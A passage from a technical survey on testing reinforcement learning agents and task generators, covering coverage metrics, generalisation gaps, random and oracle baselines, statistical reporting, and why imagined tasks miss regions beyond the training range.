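Software testers often settle for covering every combination of two values. Suppose friction, gravity and torso mass can each be low or high. There are eight combinations, but four tests are enough to include every pair:

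| Friction | Gravity | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| low | low | low |
| low | high | high |
| high | low | high |
| high | high | low |

Such a set is called a *covering array*. For ten parameters with five values each, a few dozen tests can cover all the pairs. This approach assumes that most failures depend on only a few factors at once (*TestifAI*, 2026). If the robot falls only when friction, gravity and mass are all high, the four tests above will miss the failure.

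Pairs also reveal gaps that single parameters hide. A generator that produces only "all low" and "all high" covers both values of every parameter, but only 6 of the 12 pairs. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for checking simulated driving tests, combines the two kinds of coverage in one score:

$$\text{Cov} = \alpha \sum_d w_d\,\text{Cov}_d + (1-\alpha)\,\text{Cov}_{\text{pair}}$$

$\text{Cov}_d$ is the share of values covered in dimension $d$, the weights $w_d$ add up to 1, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts of the score. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the generator above would score 75% without combining a low value with a high one, so reporting the two parts separately is more informative.

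Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *Tev*, require full pairwise coverage in a collection of 1,170 environments for training language-model agents on long computing tasks. They label each environment on 19 features and add environments until every valid pair of feature values occurs in at least one environment that has passed their validity checks. Some features, such as licence type, do not affect what the agent has to do, so a tester using this method would do better to cover only features that affect the agent's behaviour.

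### Evaluating generators of robot tasks

Robot tasks written by language models often have no list of parameters to cover. *On the Evaluation of Generative Robotic Simulations* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework for comparing systems that generate such tasks and applies it to GenSim, RoboGen and BBSEA. The framework rates the quality of individual tasks, and also measures the similarity of task descriptions, the variety of the robot's movements, and how well a trained policy generalises.

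For descriptions, a language model turns each of the $N$ task descriptions into a vector $e_i$, and the diversity score is

$$\text{div} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log\left(\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i} e_i^\top e_j\right).$$

If the average similarity of each description to the others is 0.5, the score is 0.69. Lower similarity gives a higher score. The results depended on which language model produced the vectors:

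| Generator | MiniLM | MPNet | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenSim | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| RoboGen | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| BBSEA | 1.28 | 1.10 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

BBSEA ranks first with three of the four models, and GenSim ranks first with the other. Chen and colleagues conclude that comparing text is not a reliable way to measure task diversity. They also found, with RoboGen, that vague descriptions distort such comparisons.

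One way to measure the variety of movements across tasks is to train a world model on 10, 20 or 40 recorded episodes and calculate its prediction error on all 40. If the tasks are varied, a few episodes should not be enough to predict the rest. With 10 episodes, the error was 562 for BBSEA's table-top tasks but only 16 for RoboGen's. RoboGen starts every recorded episode of a task from the same state, so its low error is partly due to how it collects data rather than to a lack of variety in its tasks.

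The two measures give conflicting results for BBSEA's drawer tasks. The task descriptions are the least varied of any group when measured with MiniLM, since many amount to opening a drawer by its handle, yet the tasks have the second-highest prediction error. The error may be high simply because the movements are hard to predict.

To test generalisation, Chen and colleagues train a policy to imitate 40 recorded episodes from a group of tasks, then test it on the same group with different object colours, arrangements and starting positions. Policies scored between 0.08 and 0.32 on GenSim's four groups, where 1 is complete success, and zero on those from the other two generators. Chen and colleagues call the test tasks unseen, but they define generalisation as solving tasks from the same distribution, so the test does not measure performance outside the training distribution. GenSim had an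 advantage because its robot chooses a few high-level movements instead of controlling every small step.

BBSEA had the highest diversity on most measures but still scored zero, so diversity did not predict generalisation here. The three measures also don't show coverage, because they aren't defined relative to a target set.

Some later work does use targets. *RoboGene* (2026) reports that its 900 generated tasks cover 63% of objects and 92% of skills. *RoboLab* (2026) calculates the share of movable objects in a scene that appear in at least one task, and the share of available success conditions that the tasks use. Both count each item separately, so a generator could score 100% while using each object in only one way. *ReGen* (2025) still relies on text similarity. *RoboPlayground* (2026) suggests that coverage gets so little attention because most robot task generators exist to supply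 training data, not tests.

### Coverage criteria from software testing

Programmers measure *code coverage*, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests runs. Code coverage is uninformative for a neural network, which runs practically the same code on every input. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. A standard set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits activated between 58% and 84% of the neurons in each of three networks.

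Neuron coverage depends on the agent's internal activations, so the same tasks can have different coverage for different agents. High neuron coverage is not evidence that the tasks cover a range of goals or friction levels.

*Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out two further difficulties in reinforcement learning: there is usually no list of requirements to test against, and the training data are generated only as the agent trains. It proposes a "pseudo-coverage" measure, where higher values are better but no value indicates complete coverage.

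The 2025 survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* describes newer criteria that count the states, pairs of state values, or combinations of state and action that the tests reach. One group of these criteria aims to cover only the ranges of states and actions observed during training, so full coverage would leave everything outside those ranges untested.

### Whether higher coverage finds more failures

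The clearest evidence on whether seeking coverage helps find failures comes from a replication of MDPFuzz, a program that repeatedly makes small changes to test tasks. It keeps a changed task if the agent's return falls or if the agent passes through unfamiliar states. The second rule is meant to increase coverage. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) ran MDPFuzz with and without this rule for 5,000 tests on each of seven problems. The version without it found at least as many failures on all seven, with 175% more for an aircraft collision-avoidance system and 33% more for a driving agent. MDPFuzz's developers had reported the opposite, but the replication team found serious bugs in their code.

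CureFuzz gives more mixed evidence. In most of its five test problems it had the highest coverage and the most crashes, but it also favours tasks with low returns, which could explain the crashes. Of its two competitors, MDPFuzz and G-Model, the one with lower coverage found more crashes in four of the five problems, with coverage measured by the 5-bin grid or, for a walking robot, the count of ground types. In a game where agents must avoid colliding, G-Model found 185 crashes to CureFuzz's 85 despite lower coverage, because it concentrated on the edges of the playing area.

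Lin, Meng and Zheng report a success for spreading tests out. Their method, PRT, places each new test in the emptiest part of the parameter range, much like farthest-point selection, and favours values that people expect to be difficult. They tested agents that failed on fewer than 1 in 400 random tasks and counted how many tests each method needed, on average, to find the first failure:

| Problem | PRT | Random | MDPFuzz |
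|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 63 | 492 | 2,341 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 70 | 533 | 616 |
| Driving a car up a hill | 444 | 2,177 | 96 |
| Humanoid walking | 525 | 1,261 | 1,268 |

PRT's tests were also the most spread out in every problem. However, in every problem except the hill, the values expected to be difficult are at the edges of the range, where PRT tends to test because it searches for empty regions. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of coverage from the benefit of testing where failures are likely. In the hill problem, PRT favoured the middle of the range, but the failures were slightly to one side, and MDPFuzz found them sooner by using low returns to guide its search.

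Failures often cluster, so a search that stays near the first failure may find many others while covering little of the task space. Coverage is therefore a more useful measure than the number of failures when the goal is to find different kinds of failure. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023), two search methods each found 13 failures on average in one problem, but one method's failures covered 66% of the groups of agent behaviour and the other's covered 41%. Lin, Meng and Zheng found that a search concentrating on known failures missed a whole region of failures in the pole-balancing problem.

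### A generator that never varies friction

Suppose a generator produces a million goals spread densely over the floor, always with friction at 1, but the robot will face friction from 0.2 to 1 in use. If the tester describes tasks only by goal position, measured coverage is 100%, even though no task tests friction below 1.

If the target set includes friction, with a tolerance of 0.1, the generator covers only tasks with friction between 0.9 and 1, which are an eighth of the targets if friction is evenly spread. The largest gap in friction is 0.8, and adding more goals would not reduce it. A grid with five friction levels would show full coverage of goals but 20% coverage of friction.

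Coverage can still be overstated when the task description includes friction, if the distance gives friction too little weight. If a friction change of 0.8 counts for less than a goal shift of 0.05, and the tolerance is 0.05, coverage returns to almost 100%. A learned distance may underweight friction unintentionally, because an encoder trained only on tasks with the same friction gets no training signal for representing friction.

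The tester therefore has to list the relevant parameters from knowledge of where the agent will work, not from the generator's settings. Even then, tasks with different parameter values may test the same abilities. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), which generates industrial robot tasks, makes this point about layouts and leaves open which physical variations matter.

To settle the question for friction, the tester can run the agent on a few goals, each at several friction levels in the real simulator. If its regret hardly changes, as with Ndir and colleagues' four-legged robot on unfamiliar torso masses, one friction level may be enough for those goals. If the agent fails, as their pendulum agent did on unfamiliar lengths, the million goals cover only a small part of the conditions it will face.

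## Reading a score on unseen tasks

Suppose a robot reaches 60% of the goals outside its training disc. To judge that score, we need to know how many of those goals a robot moving at random would reach and how many the best possible robot would reach. We also need to know how many goals the test used, because a score based on a few goals is less reliable than one based on hundreds.

### The generalisation gap

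The most common summary of such a test is the *generalisation gap*, the average return on the training tasks minus the average return on the test tasks. Kirk and colleagues write it as

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = \mathbf{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{train}}}) - \mathbf{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{test}}}),$$

where the two terms are the policy's scores on the training contexts and on the test contexts. An agent that averages 8 on its training levels and 6 on new ones has a gap of 2.

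An agent can have a small gap between its training and test scores and still perform badly. Kirk and colleagues point out that a random policy is likely to have a gap of about zero, because it does equally badly everywhere. A change that makes an agent worse on its training tasks also narrows the gap, even if its test score stays the same.

A large gap can also be harmless. Even a flawless robot gets a lower return when the test goals are farther away than the training goals. When the test tasks use a different kind of reward, the size of the gap is useful only for comparing agents that faced the same tasks.

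Kirk and colleagues recommend the test return as the main measure. They would use the gap between training and test returns to separate agents with similar test returns, or to inform users who mostly want assurance that the agent will perform as well in use as in training.

### What a random policy scores

Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, proposes interpreting the generalization gap against the return of a policy that picks actions uniformly at random on the same levels, a baseline that takes minutes to measure. For each of eight Procgen games, Keshari trained six agents with PPO on 200 levels for 8 million steps, using two network designs and three random seeds, and tested them on 100 held-out levels.

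These agents output a probability for each of Procgen's 15 actions. A tester can *sample* an action from those probabilities or always take the most probable one, which is the *greedy* rule. Keshari tested every agent both ways. The average returns on held-out levels were:

| Game | Random baseline | Sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
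| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In Miner, the same trained networks on the same levels score five times the baseline when they sample actions and about half the baseline when they act greedily. This happened in all six runs. But acting greedily beat sampling in all six FruitBot runs and five of the six BossFight runs, so no correction factor can convert one kind of score into the other.

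The greedy agents may fail because they can repeat the same failing move indefinitely, while a sampled agent eventually does something else. The study does not isolate this mechanism, but it is likelier than another possible reason, which is that several of Procgen's actions do the same thing. Suppose a Miner agent gives 20% probability to each of three actions that move left and 25% to moving up. It moves left 60% of the time when sampled, but the greedy rule always moves it up. Keshari tested this explanation by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing, and the scores did not recover (0.47 in Miner and 0.08 in Heist).

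The sampled policies scored clearly above the baseline in five games. Results for BigFish and BossFight were inconclusive because the two network designs scored very differently. In Heist, which gives a reward of 10 for completing a level and nothing otherwise, the agents completed about 29% of the held-out levels and random play completed about 32%, a difference easily explained by chance.

The gap would have been a misleading measure of these policies. In Heist, the greedy policy scores below random play on both the training and the held-out levels, yet its gap of 0.71 makes it seem to generalise better than the sampled policy, whose gap is 1.54. The random policy itself has a gap of 0.39 in Heist, perhaps because the held-out levels are slightly harder or just by chance. Subtracting the random policy's scores from the sampled policy's lowers the sampled policy's gap to 1.15.

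*Entropy*, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions, can wrongly flag a policy as near-random. With the cut-offs Keshari chose, it flagged six of the eight games, including Miner and FruitBot, where the sampled policies scored far above the baseline. Between 32% and 66% of the entropy came from spreading probability over equivalent actions.

### Longer training

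Keshari also trained agents on three of the games for 25 million steps. The sampled returns changed as follows:

| Game | Training levels | Held-out levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 18.1 → 30.0 | 18.4 → 27.9 | −0.2 → 2.1 |
| FruitBot | 24.1 → 26.9 | 22.9 → 21.0 | 1.2 → 5.9 |
| Heist | 4.4 → 6.9 | 2.9 → 3.0 | 1.5 → 3.9 |

The gap grew in all three games, but the held-out return rose a lot in StarPilot, fell a little in FruitBot and stayed at the random baseline in Heist. A reader who saw only the gaps could not tell these outcomes apart. (The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so training length may not be the only cause of the changes.)

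The random baseline is a low bar. Procgen's designers trained agents that could not see the screen, and Keshari lists their scores as a stricter reference. A blind agent scores 1.5 in Dodgeball, more than the sighted agents' 1.09, and 5 in CoinRun, not far below their 5.72. Most of the agents in the study were weaker than those from standard Procgen training. When training makes one action clearly the most probable in each state, the choice of rule for selecting actions should matter less.

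### The action rule in published code

Keshari read the released code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025 to find out which rule other researchers use to choose actions during testing. Eleven of the projects test on held-out levels, and all eleven sample the actions of their PPO-style agents. In nine of those, the test code never sets the rule explicitly, and it samples because of a default setting or because it reuses the training code.

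Six of the eleven projects also report a running average of test returns collected while the agent is still learning. This average mixes returns from several versions of the policy, so it does not exactly measure any one of them. The audit shows that a reader often has to check the code to learn which policy a score describes. It does not show that any published gap between training and test returns is wrong, because the projects measure both in the same way.

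### References for the top of the scale

Lee and Chung, like Kim and colleagues, compare their methods with an *oracle*, an agent that trains on the test tasks as well as the training tasks. If the oracle does well, the algorithm can learn the test tasks, so a poor score from an agent trained only on the training tasks suggests a failure to generalise. If the oracle also does badly, the tasks may be impossible or the algorithm may be too weak.

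A better agent could beat the oracle's score, which Kim and colleagues call an upper bound, because the oracle is also an imperfectly trained network and divides its training among more tasks.

Lee and Chung argue that no ordinary agent can match the oracle even in theory, because the oracle has information about where the test goals may be. On their grid, it can search the test cells on its way to the outermost training goals. This advantage matters in the first episodes, but their main results use only the fourth and last episode. Two episodes are enough to search the whole grid, so a perfect searcher without the oracle's information would have found the goal by the fourth and would go straight to it, as the oracle does.

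Another reference point is a planner that is given the true dynamics. Its score is a lower bound on the best possible return for an agent that also has them, so regret calculated from a weak planner is too small. Pan expresses scores as a percentage of the planner's success rate. The program that had to infer TAPE's hidden rule scores 108% on the held-out rules, because the planner looks only a few moves ahead. An exhaustive planner would find the true maximum, but an agent that has to discover the dynamics as it goes may be unable to reach it.

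A *solvability check* shows only that some sequence of actions completes the task. It rules out impossibility as the reason for a score of zero, but it doesn't show what score an agent should be able to reach. If a prize is behind one of two identical doors and the agent may open only one, the task is always solvable, yet no agent can succeed more than half the time.

With a reference at each end, a tester can put tasks with different rewards on one scale. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, describe the usual formula:

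$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent's return} - \text{low reference}}{\text{high reference} - \text{low reference}}$$

The formula is unreliable when the two references are close together. If random play gets 1.0 and the oracle 1.1, an agent with a return of 1.2 has a normalised score of 2, which may just be noise.

### Many runs, few tasks

LDM's tests with simulated robots use four directions, four goals and five speeds, and TAVT's use three to five tasks each. The error bars show the spread over eight training runs for LDM and five for TAVT. They indicate how much retraining the agent would change the score on these tasks, but not how much testing it on other tasks from the same range would change the score.

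Suppose a tester trains a robot five times and tests each version on four goals at radius 0.6. Every version reaches the northern, eastern and southern goals about 90% of the time and the western one about 10% of the time. The five averages are 69%, 70%, 70%, 70% and 71%. The book *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple 95% confidence interval for an average of $n$ scores,

$$\bar X \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

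where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $t_{n-1}$ is a factor that grows as $n$ shrinks. Over the five runs, $s$ is 0.7 points and the interval is 70% ± 0.9. Over the four goals, $s$ is 40 points and the interval is 70% ± 64. The second interval extends past 100%, because the formula assumes roughly bell-shaped data, but four goals clearly reveal very little about the rest of the circle.

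More training runs would not help. If scores vary by $\sigma_T$ between tasks and $\sigma_R$ between runs, the standard error of an average over $M$ tasks and $N$ runs is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{N}}.$$

In the example this is 20 points. Increasing the number of runs from five to 100 leaves it unchanged, but increasing the number of goals from four to 100 reduces it to 4 points. Adding a goal also takes far less computation than adding a run, because a goal needs only a few episodes, while a run requires training another agent.

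The interval over tasks is valid only if the tester draws the tasks at random from a stated range. Lee and Chung used a fixed set so that the choice of tasks would not affect the results. This makes the comparison between methods fair, but their four goals, set at right angles, are not a random sample of the goals in a ring.

The choice of tasks can change a conclusion even with many levels. Keshari compared the two network designs on Heist three times, using the same trained agents but drawing new held-out levels each time. The p-value for the difference in held-out return ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, so whether the difference counted as significant depended on the draw.

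### Reporting both kinds of variation

With four or five tasks, it is simplest to report the score on each one. With more, a tester can draw a *performance profile*, which shows the share of scores above each threshold. Agarwal and colleagues recommend this method. For the robot above, the profile would show that only 75% of scores exceed a threshold of 50%, which reveals the failure in the west.

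Agarwal and colleagues calculate their intervals with a *stratified bootstrap*, which randomly redraws the runs within each task, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the average thousands of times. The tasks stay the same, which suits a fixed set of Atari games but leaves out the variation between goals in a ring. To include that variation, the bootstrap should redraw the tasks as well. If each agent is tested on all the tasks, the bootstrap should also redraw whole agents, because one unlucky training run may lower the scores on every task.

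Their preferred average, the *interquartile mean*, discards the top and bottom quarters of the scores. It gives steadier results from few runs, but it can hide the failures that an out-of-distribution test is meant to find. In the example, the bottom quarter consists of all five scores on the western goal, so the interquartile mean is about 90%.

The number of runs still matters for comparing methods. In *CRAX* (2026), a set of safety benchmarks, the 95% interval was about ±90% of the average score with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. Researchers disagree about how many runs are enough. Agarwal and colleagues found that their intervals were reliable with about ten or more runs on each of 26 Atari games, while *Position* (2024) reports that its comparisons required at least 100 runs per algorithm and environment.

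Someone who will use a single trained agent also needs to know how much individual agents differ. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that a confidence interval around the average doesn't measure this, only how well the researchers know the average. The paper suggests a *tolerance interval*, which estimates the range that contains a given share of agents.

### Scores that cannot be subtracted

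A generalisation gap requires two scores from the same policy. Kim and colleagues' MetaWorld results for variBAD come from two agents trained on different goals. One trained on goals from the whole box and reached 73% of goals in the ordinary Reach test. The other trained only on goals from the box's inner block and reached 82% in the test with outer goals. Subtracting the second score from the first gives −9 points, but this difference mixes the effects of different training and different tests, so it doesn't show that variBAD does better outside its training range.

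Calculating the gap for the second agent also requires its score on goals from the inner block, which the published table does not include. Readers can still use the table to compare methods within one test, since they all trained on the same range of goals.

### Tuning and practice on the test tasks

A developer can fit a method to the test tasks without training on them, by using the test scores to choose settings. Lee and Chung's choice of $\beta$ for the four-legged robot, which improved its test returns, is a mild example. A score obtained this way is evidence that some setting of the method works on those tasks, but weaker evidence that the method would work on tasks the developer knew nothing about.

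Choosing when to stop training has the same effect. Agarwal and colleagues found that some papers on Atari games reported the highest score during training instead of the final one. CURL appeared to beat an older method, DER, partly for this reason. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's rule, it scored far higher than CURL's published result. Noise alone can raise the highest score considerably. If an agent's true success rate is 50% throughout and each test has a standard error of 5 points, the best of ten tests will average about 58%.

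The usual remedy is to set aside a third group of tasks for such choices. For the robot trained inside the disc, the developer could tune the settings on goals between radius 0.5 and 0.55 and run one final test between 0.6 and 0.7. The best settings for the nearer ring may not suit the farther one, as with LDM's $\beta$, but a developer who can't see the farther ring in advance would face the same problem once the robot is deployed.

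Letting the agent practise on the test tasks also changes what its score is evidence for, because the test is no longer zero-shot. Ajay and colleagues allow DiAMetR 250 selection trials, so its scores are evidence of adaptation to a new task distribution. A tester can separate zero-shot performance from adaptation by plotting the score against the amount of practice, starting from none. The starting point shows what the agent carries over from training, and the slope shows how quickly it adapts.

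The practice goals should also differ from the scoring goals, or the agent may remember where they were. Even with separate goals, if the agent updates its policy while practising throughout the outer ring, that ring becomes part of its training range.

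## Why imagined tasks cover only part of what lies beyond training

A score describes only the tasks in the test, however carefully the tester reads it. If a learned model imagined those tasks, whole regions beyond the training range may be missing. There is a general argument for expecting this:

1. Researchers fit the generator only to the training tasks.
2. Many different generators fit those tasks equally well but produce different tasks elsewhere.
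3. The training tasks do not show which of these generators is right.
4. The tasks that a generator produces beyond the training range therefore depend on structure that its designers built in, such as the formula for the reward, the type of network and the training method.

If the argument is sound, a generator is reliable outside the training range only where its built-in structure matches the real tasks there.

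### Equal fit inside the range, different tasks outside

Suppose a decoder turns one latent number $z$ into the distance of a goal from the robot's starting point. The training goals all lie within 0.5, and their values of $z$ run from 0 to 2. One decoder outputs $0.25z$. Another does the same up to $z=2$ and outputs 0.5 for anything higher. They agree on every training goal, but at $z=2.8$ the first puts a goal at 0.7 and the second puts it at 0.5. Widening the distribution of $z$ therefore produces goals beyond the training range only with the first decoder.

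Real networks differ in much the same way. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the output of a two-layer network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass on positive ones unchanged, quickly becomes linear outside the training range, along any direction from the origin. Networks of tanh units, which level off for large inputs, tend towards a constant instead, according to *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022). A routine choice of unit can therefore determine whether imagined goals extend well beyond the training range or stop near its edge.

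The general name for this problem is *underspecification*. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) applies the term to any training procedure that could return many models with similar error on the training distribution. The definition in *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) also requires the models to make different predictions outside that distribution.

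Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how large the differences can be. They studied reward models, networks that score a language model's answers by how much people would like them. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. On held-out data from the training distribution, the models in each set of 25 were almost equally accurate. On summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds were each used to pick the best of 16 new summaries, their picks differed more than half the time. Some of those picks may have been near-ties, though each model also gave clearly lower scores to the other's picks.

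*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports similar disagreement among ten reward models. The differences varied from answer to answer, so they were not just constant offsets between the models' scores.

This evidence is indirect because reward models score answers and do not generate tasks. PLATO is a closer case. Its ten decoders disagreed far more on held-out hopping-robot tasks than on training tasks.

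### Whether the data can choose

More training tasks from the same range do not show which generator is right. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted a small ReLU network to the curve $x^2$. Increasing the number of sample points from 5 to 150 reduced the network's error inside the sampled range from 0.399 to 0.052, mainly because the network learned where to bend. Outside that range, there are no points to guide further bends, so the network's last straight piece continues indefinitely while the curve bends away from it.

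A developer can still get some evidence about extrapolation by holding back part of the training range. For the robot, this means fitting the decoder to goals within radius 0.4 and checking it on goals between 0.4 and 0.5. A network will pass if it continues the trend and fail if it levels off at the edge of its data. But going from 0.5 to 0.6 still requires assuming that the trend continues, and the check works only for parameters that vary in training, so it can't be used for friction if friction was always 1.

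Disagreement among several models is another possible warning sign, and PLATO uses it to give doubtful predictions less weight. But it fails when all the models make the same mistake. Rocha and colleagues tested groups of networks on a wave-like function, far from the training data. The groups were confidently wrong on the 56.3% of distant questions that a model that had found the exact rule could answer from the training data alone.

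### The built-in structure of DiAMetR, LDM and TAVT

DiAMetR did worse on shifted test goals when its decoder was unstructured, which fits the argument. Ajay and colleagues credit the built-in formula with helping rewards extrapolate. The formula guarantees that each imagined reward has one clean peak, but an ordinary network still determines where the peak goes, so there may be positions outside the disc where no latent vector produces a goal.

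Rocha and colleagues claim more generally that a model is right outside its training data only if its form is equivalent to the process that produced the data. In the successful designs they review, people supplied that form.

Lee and Chung's running robot shows how much can depend on the match. The main part of its reward is $-|v-u|$, where $v$ is its speed and $u$ is the target speed. Doubling both speeds doubles this reward, so it is linear along any line from the origin, and a ReLU network could continue it correctly to higher speeds. With $-(v-u)^2$, doubling both speeds would quadruple the reward, and the network could not keep up. Both formulas reward running at the target speed, but only the first suits the network. (Even then, the latent vector has to change in step with the target speed.)

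LDM had to change VariBAD's decoder in two ways to generate new goals on the grid. VariBAD's decoder has a separate output for each training goal, so it cannot represent a reward anywhere else. Lee and Chung replaced these outputs with a single one that can apply to any cell. They also had to add dropout, because a decoder that generated no new goals fit the training data better.

LDM also missed eight of the 27 test goals, but this is weaker evidence. The decoder may never have produced rewards at those goals, or the agent may have failed to learn to search there. The second explanation is plausible for at least some of the missed goals, because the latent vectors of the test tasks lay between those of the inner and outer training goals, as they should.

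TAVT's overestimated returns are evidence that its imagined tasks are inaccurate, not that some are missing. Kim and colleagues traced the overestimation mainly to the imagined next states and found that errors in imagined rewards had little effect.

According to Rocha and colleagues, a result inherits the limits of every fitted component used to compute it, and of no others. This rule helps explain the difference. The estimate of future return depends directly on the next state, so any error in an imagined next state carries over into the estimate.

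*Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the same problem by raising the estimated value of recorded actions, which discourages the agent from relying on imagined ones. This keeps the agent close to real experience, as TAVT does by blending real and imagined next states. Both methods gain accuracy but lose some novelty.

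Methods that imagine only rewards also leave the dynamics as they were in training. Grigsby and colleagues tested the effects of varying layouts and reward functions in ColorGrid, a small world where the agent has to find the cell with the highest reward and stay there. Adding either new layouts or new reward functions improved a standard meta-reinforcement learning agent, but closing the gap between training and test tasks took a diverse mixture of both. A method that generates only rewards would not supply the new layouts.

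### Structure that real tasks share

One reply is that built-in structure is often right, because real tasks have a lot in common. Walking to a goal at radius 0.6 is much like walking to one at 0.5. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports this for held-out tasks whose values fell between those in training, where returns were close to ordinary returns. The gap was larger for tasks whose values fell beyond those in training.

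In *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022) show mathematically how shared structure helps. They ask how many training tasks an agent needs to do well on new tasks from the same distribution. Their method places a small bell curve around the parameters of each training task, averages the curves to estimate the task distribution, and trains a policy on tasks drawn from the estimate.

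They measure regret against the best policy that knows the task distribution but not the current task, a fairer comparison than Ajay and colleagues' policy that knows the goal. With probability at least $1-1/n$, the regret is at most

$$2\,C_{\max}\,T\,|\Theta|\,C_d\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{2\alpha+d}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training tasks, $d$ the number of task parameters, $T$ the number of steps, $C_{\max}$ the largest cost of one step, and $|\Theta|$ the volume of the parameter space. The constant $C_d$ depends on $d$ and the distribution, and $\alpha$, which is at most 1, measures how smooth the distribution is.

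The number of parameters matters most. With $\alpha=1$, and ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound takes 8 times as many training tasks for one parameter, 16 times as many for two and 4,096 times as many for ten. The number of parameters depends on how the researcher describes the tasks. A full table of next-cell and reward probabilities for LDM's 49-cell grid, with its five actions and two possible rewards, has 12,495 entries, but two coordinates are enough to specify the goal.

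Rimon and colleagues therefore prove a second bound for tasks that vary mainly in a few directions. Their method finds the directions in which the training tasks vary most, estimates the task distribution only in those directions, and converts the results back into full task parameters. The exponent in this bound depends on the smaller number of directions. The bound also includes a term for the error this compression introduces, part of which remains no matter how many training tasks there are.

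This gain in efficiency makes the generated tasks less novel. If every training goal lies on an east–west line, the method drops the north–south direction, and every goal it generates lies on the same line. The bell curves reach a little beyond the ends of the line, but they become narrower as the number of training tasks grows. Narrowing them is sensible for estimating the training distribution, but it also keeps the generated goals closer to the training goals.

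The bounds also do not cover tasks outside the training range. They rest on a simpler result, that regret is at most $2C_{\max}T$ times the total absolute difference between the true and estimated distributions. If the test distribution does not overlap the estimate at all, this difference is 2 and the limit is $4C_{\max}T$, which is more regret than any policy could have. Liu's bound has a similar weakness because its mismatch term does not include the number of training tasks, so adding tasks from the same range cannot reduce that term.

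### The half-circle experiment

Rimon and colleagues tried the idea in an environment where the agent has to find a goal on a half-circle. They added it to variBAD by placing the bell curves around latent vectors and decoding new samples into what they call dream environments. They trained agents on 10, 20, 30 or 40 goals and tested them on 50 others from the same half-circle, with 15 random seeds.

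The dream environments raised the average return on the test goals when there were 20 or 30 training goals, an advantage Rimon and colleagues describe as modest. With 40, ordinary variBAD was already close to optimal, and with 10 both versions failed. Imagined tasks helped only when the training goals were dense enough to show the pattern but still left gaps to fill.

Random weighted averages of latent vectors, as in LDM, did worse than the bell curves. This is probably because the goals lie on a half-circle, and the average of two points on it falls inside, where there are no goals. Averaging suited LDM's own experiments better because the test goals lay between the training goals, so it moved the imagined tasks toward them.

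### Useful practice from unrealistic tasks

Another reply is that an imagined task need not match any real one. Lee and Chung acknowledge that LDM cannot reproduce the test tasks' exact rewards without information about those tasks. But on the grid, a blurred reward somewhere among the test cells was enough to make the agent search there, and once it found the real goal, it could return to it.

This is a good defence of imagined tasks for training. A generator can help with real tasks it never produces, so counting the real tasks it does produce would understate its value. The agent still has to practise the right kind of behaviour, however. Searching more cells prepares it for a goal in a new cell, but not for a task that requires visiting two cells in order.

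The defence applies to training but not to testing. An agent can learn to search from a blurred reward, but an evaluator cannot use that reward to check whether the agent stopped in the right place.

### Knowledge from outside the training tasks

Pretrained models challenge the argument more directly, because they have learned from much more than the agent's training tasks, and the argument depends on the generator being fitted only to those tasks. A language model that writes environments can add a bridge to a simulator even if no training task had one. Google's video model could show a robot handling objects that the robot's policy had never trained on.

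Some indirect evidence suggests that pretraining also helps agents with new kinds of task. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trained a language-model agent on four kinds of household task in the ALFWorld simulator and tested it on two others. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent succeeded on 58.1% of tasks that involved cooling an object and 36.0% of those that involved two objects. Meta-reinforcement learning raised these rates to 81.0% and 50.2%, compared with 89.5% to 100% on the four familiar kinds.

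Pretraining probably contributed to the result, since a language model's pretraining data includes text about fridges. The experiment did not isolate that effect, because it compared two training methods rather than agents with and without pretraining. Cooling an object is also much like heating one, which was a training task, and the experiment did not test a task generator.

Pretraining expands what a generator can produce, often greatly, but does not remove its limits. Google's video model, for example, still had trouble with contact between objects. Pretraining also makes the limits harder to locate, because nobody can list everything a video model has learned from, as a tester can with the goals in a robot's training disc.

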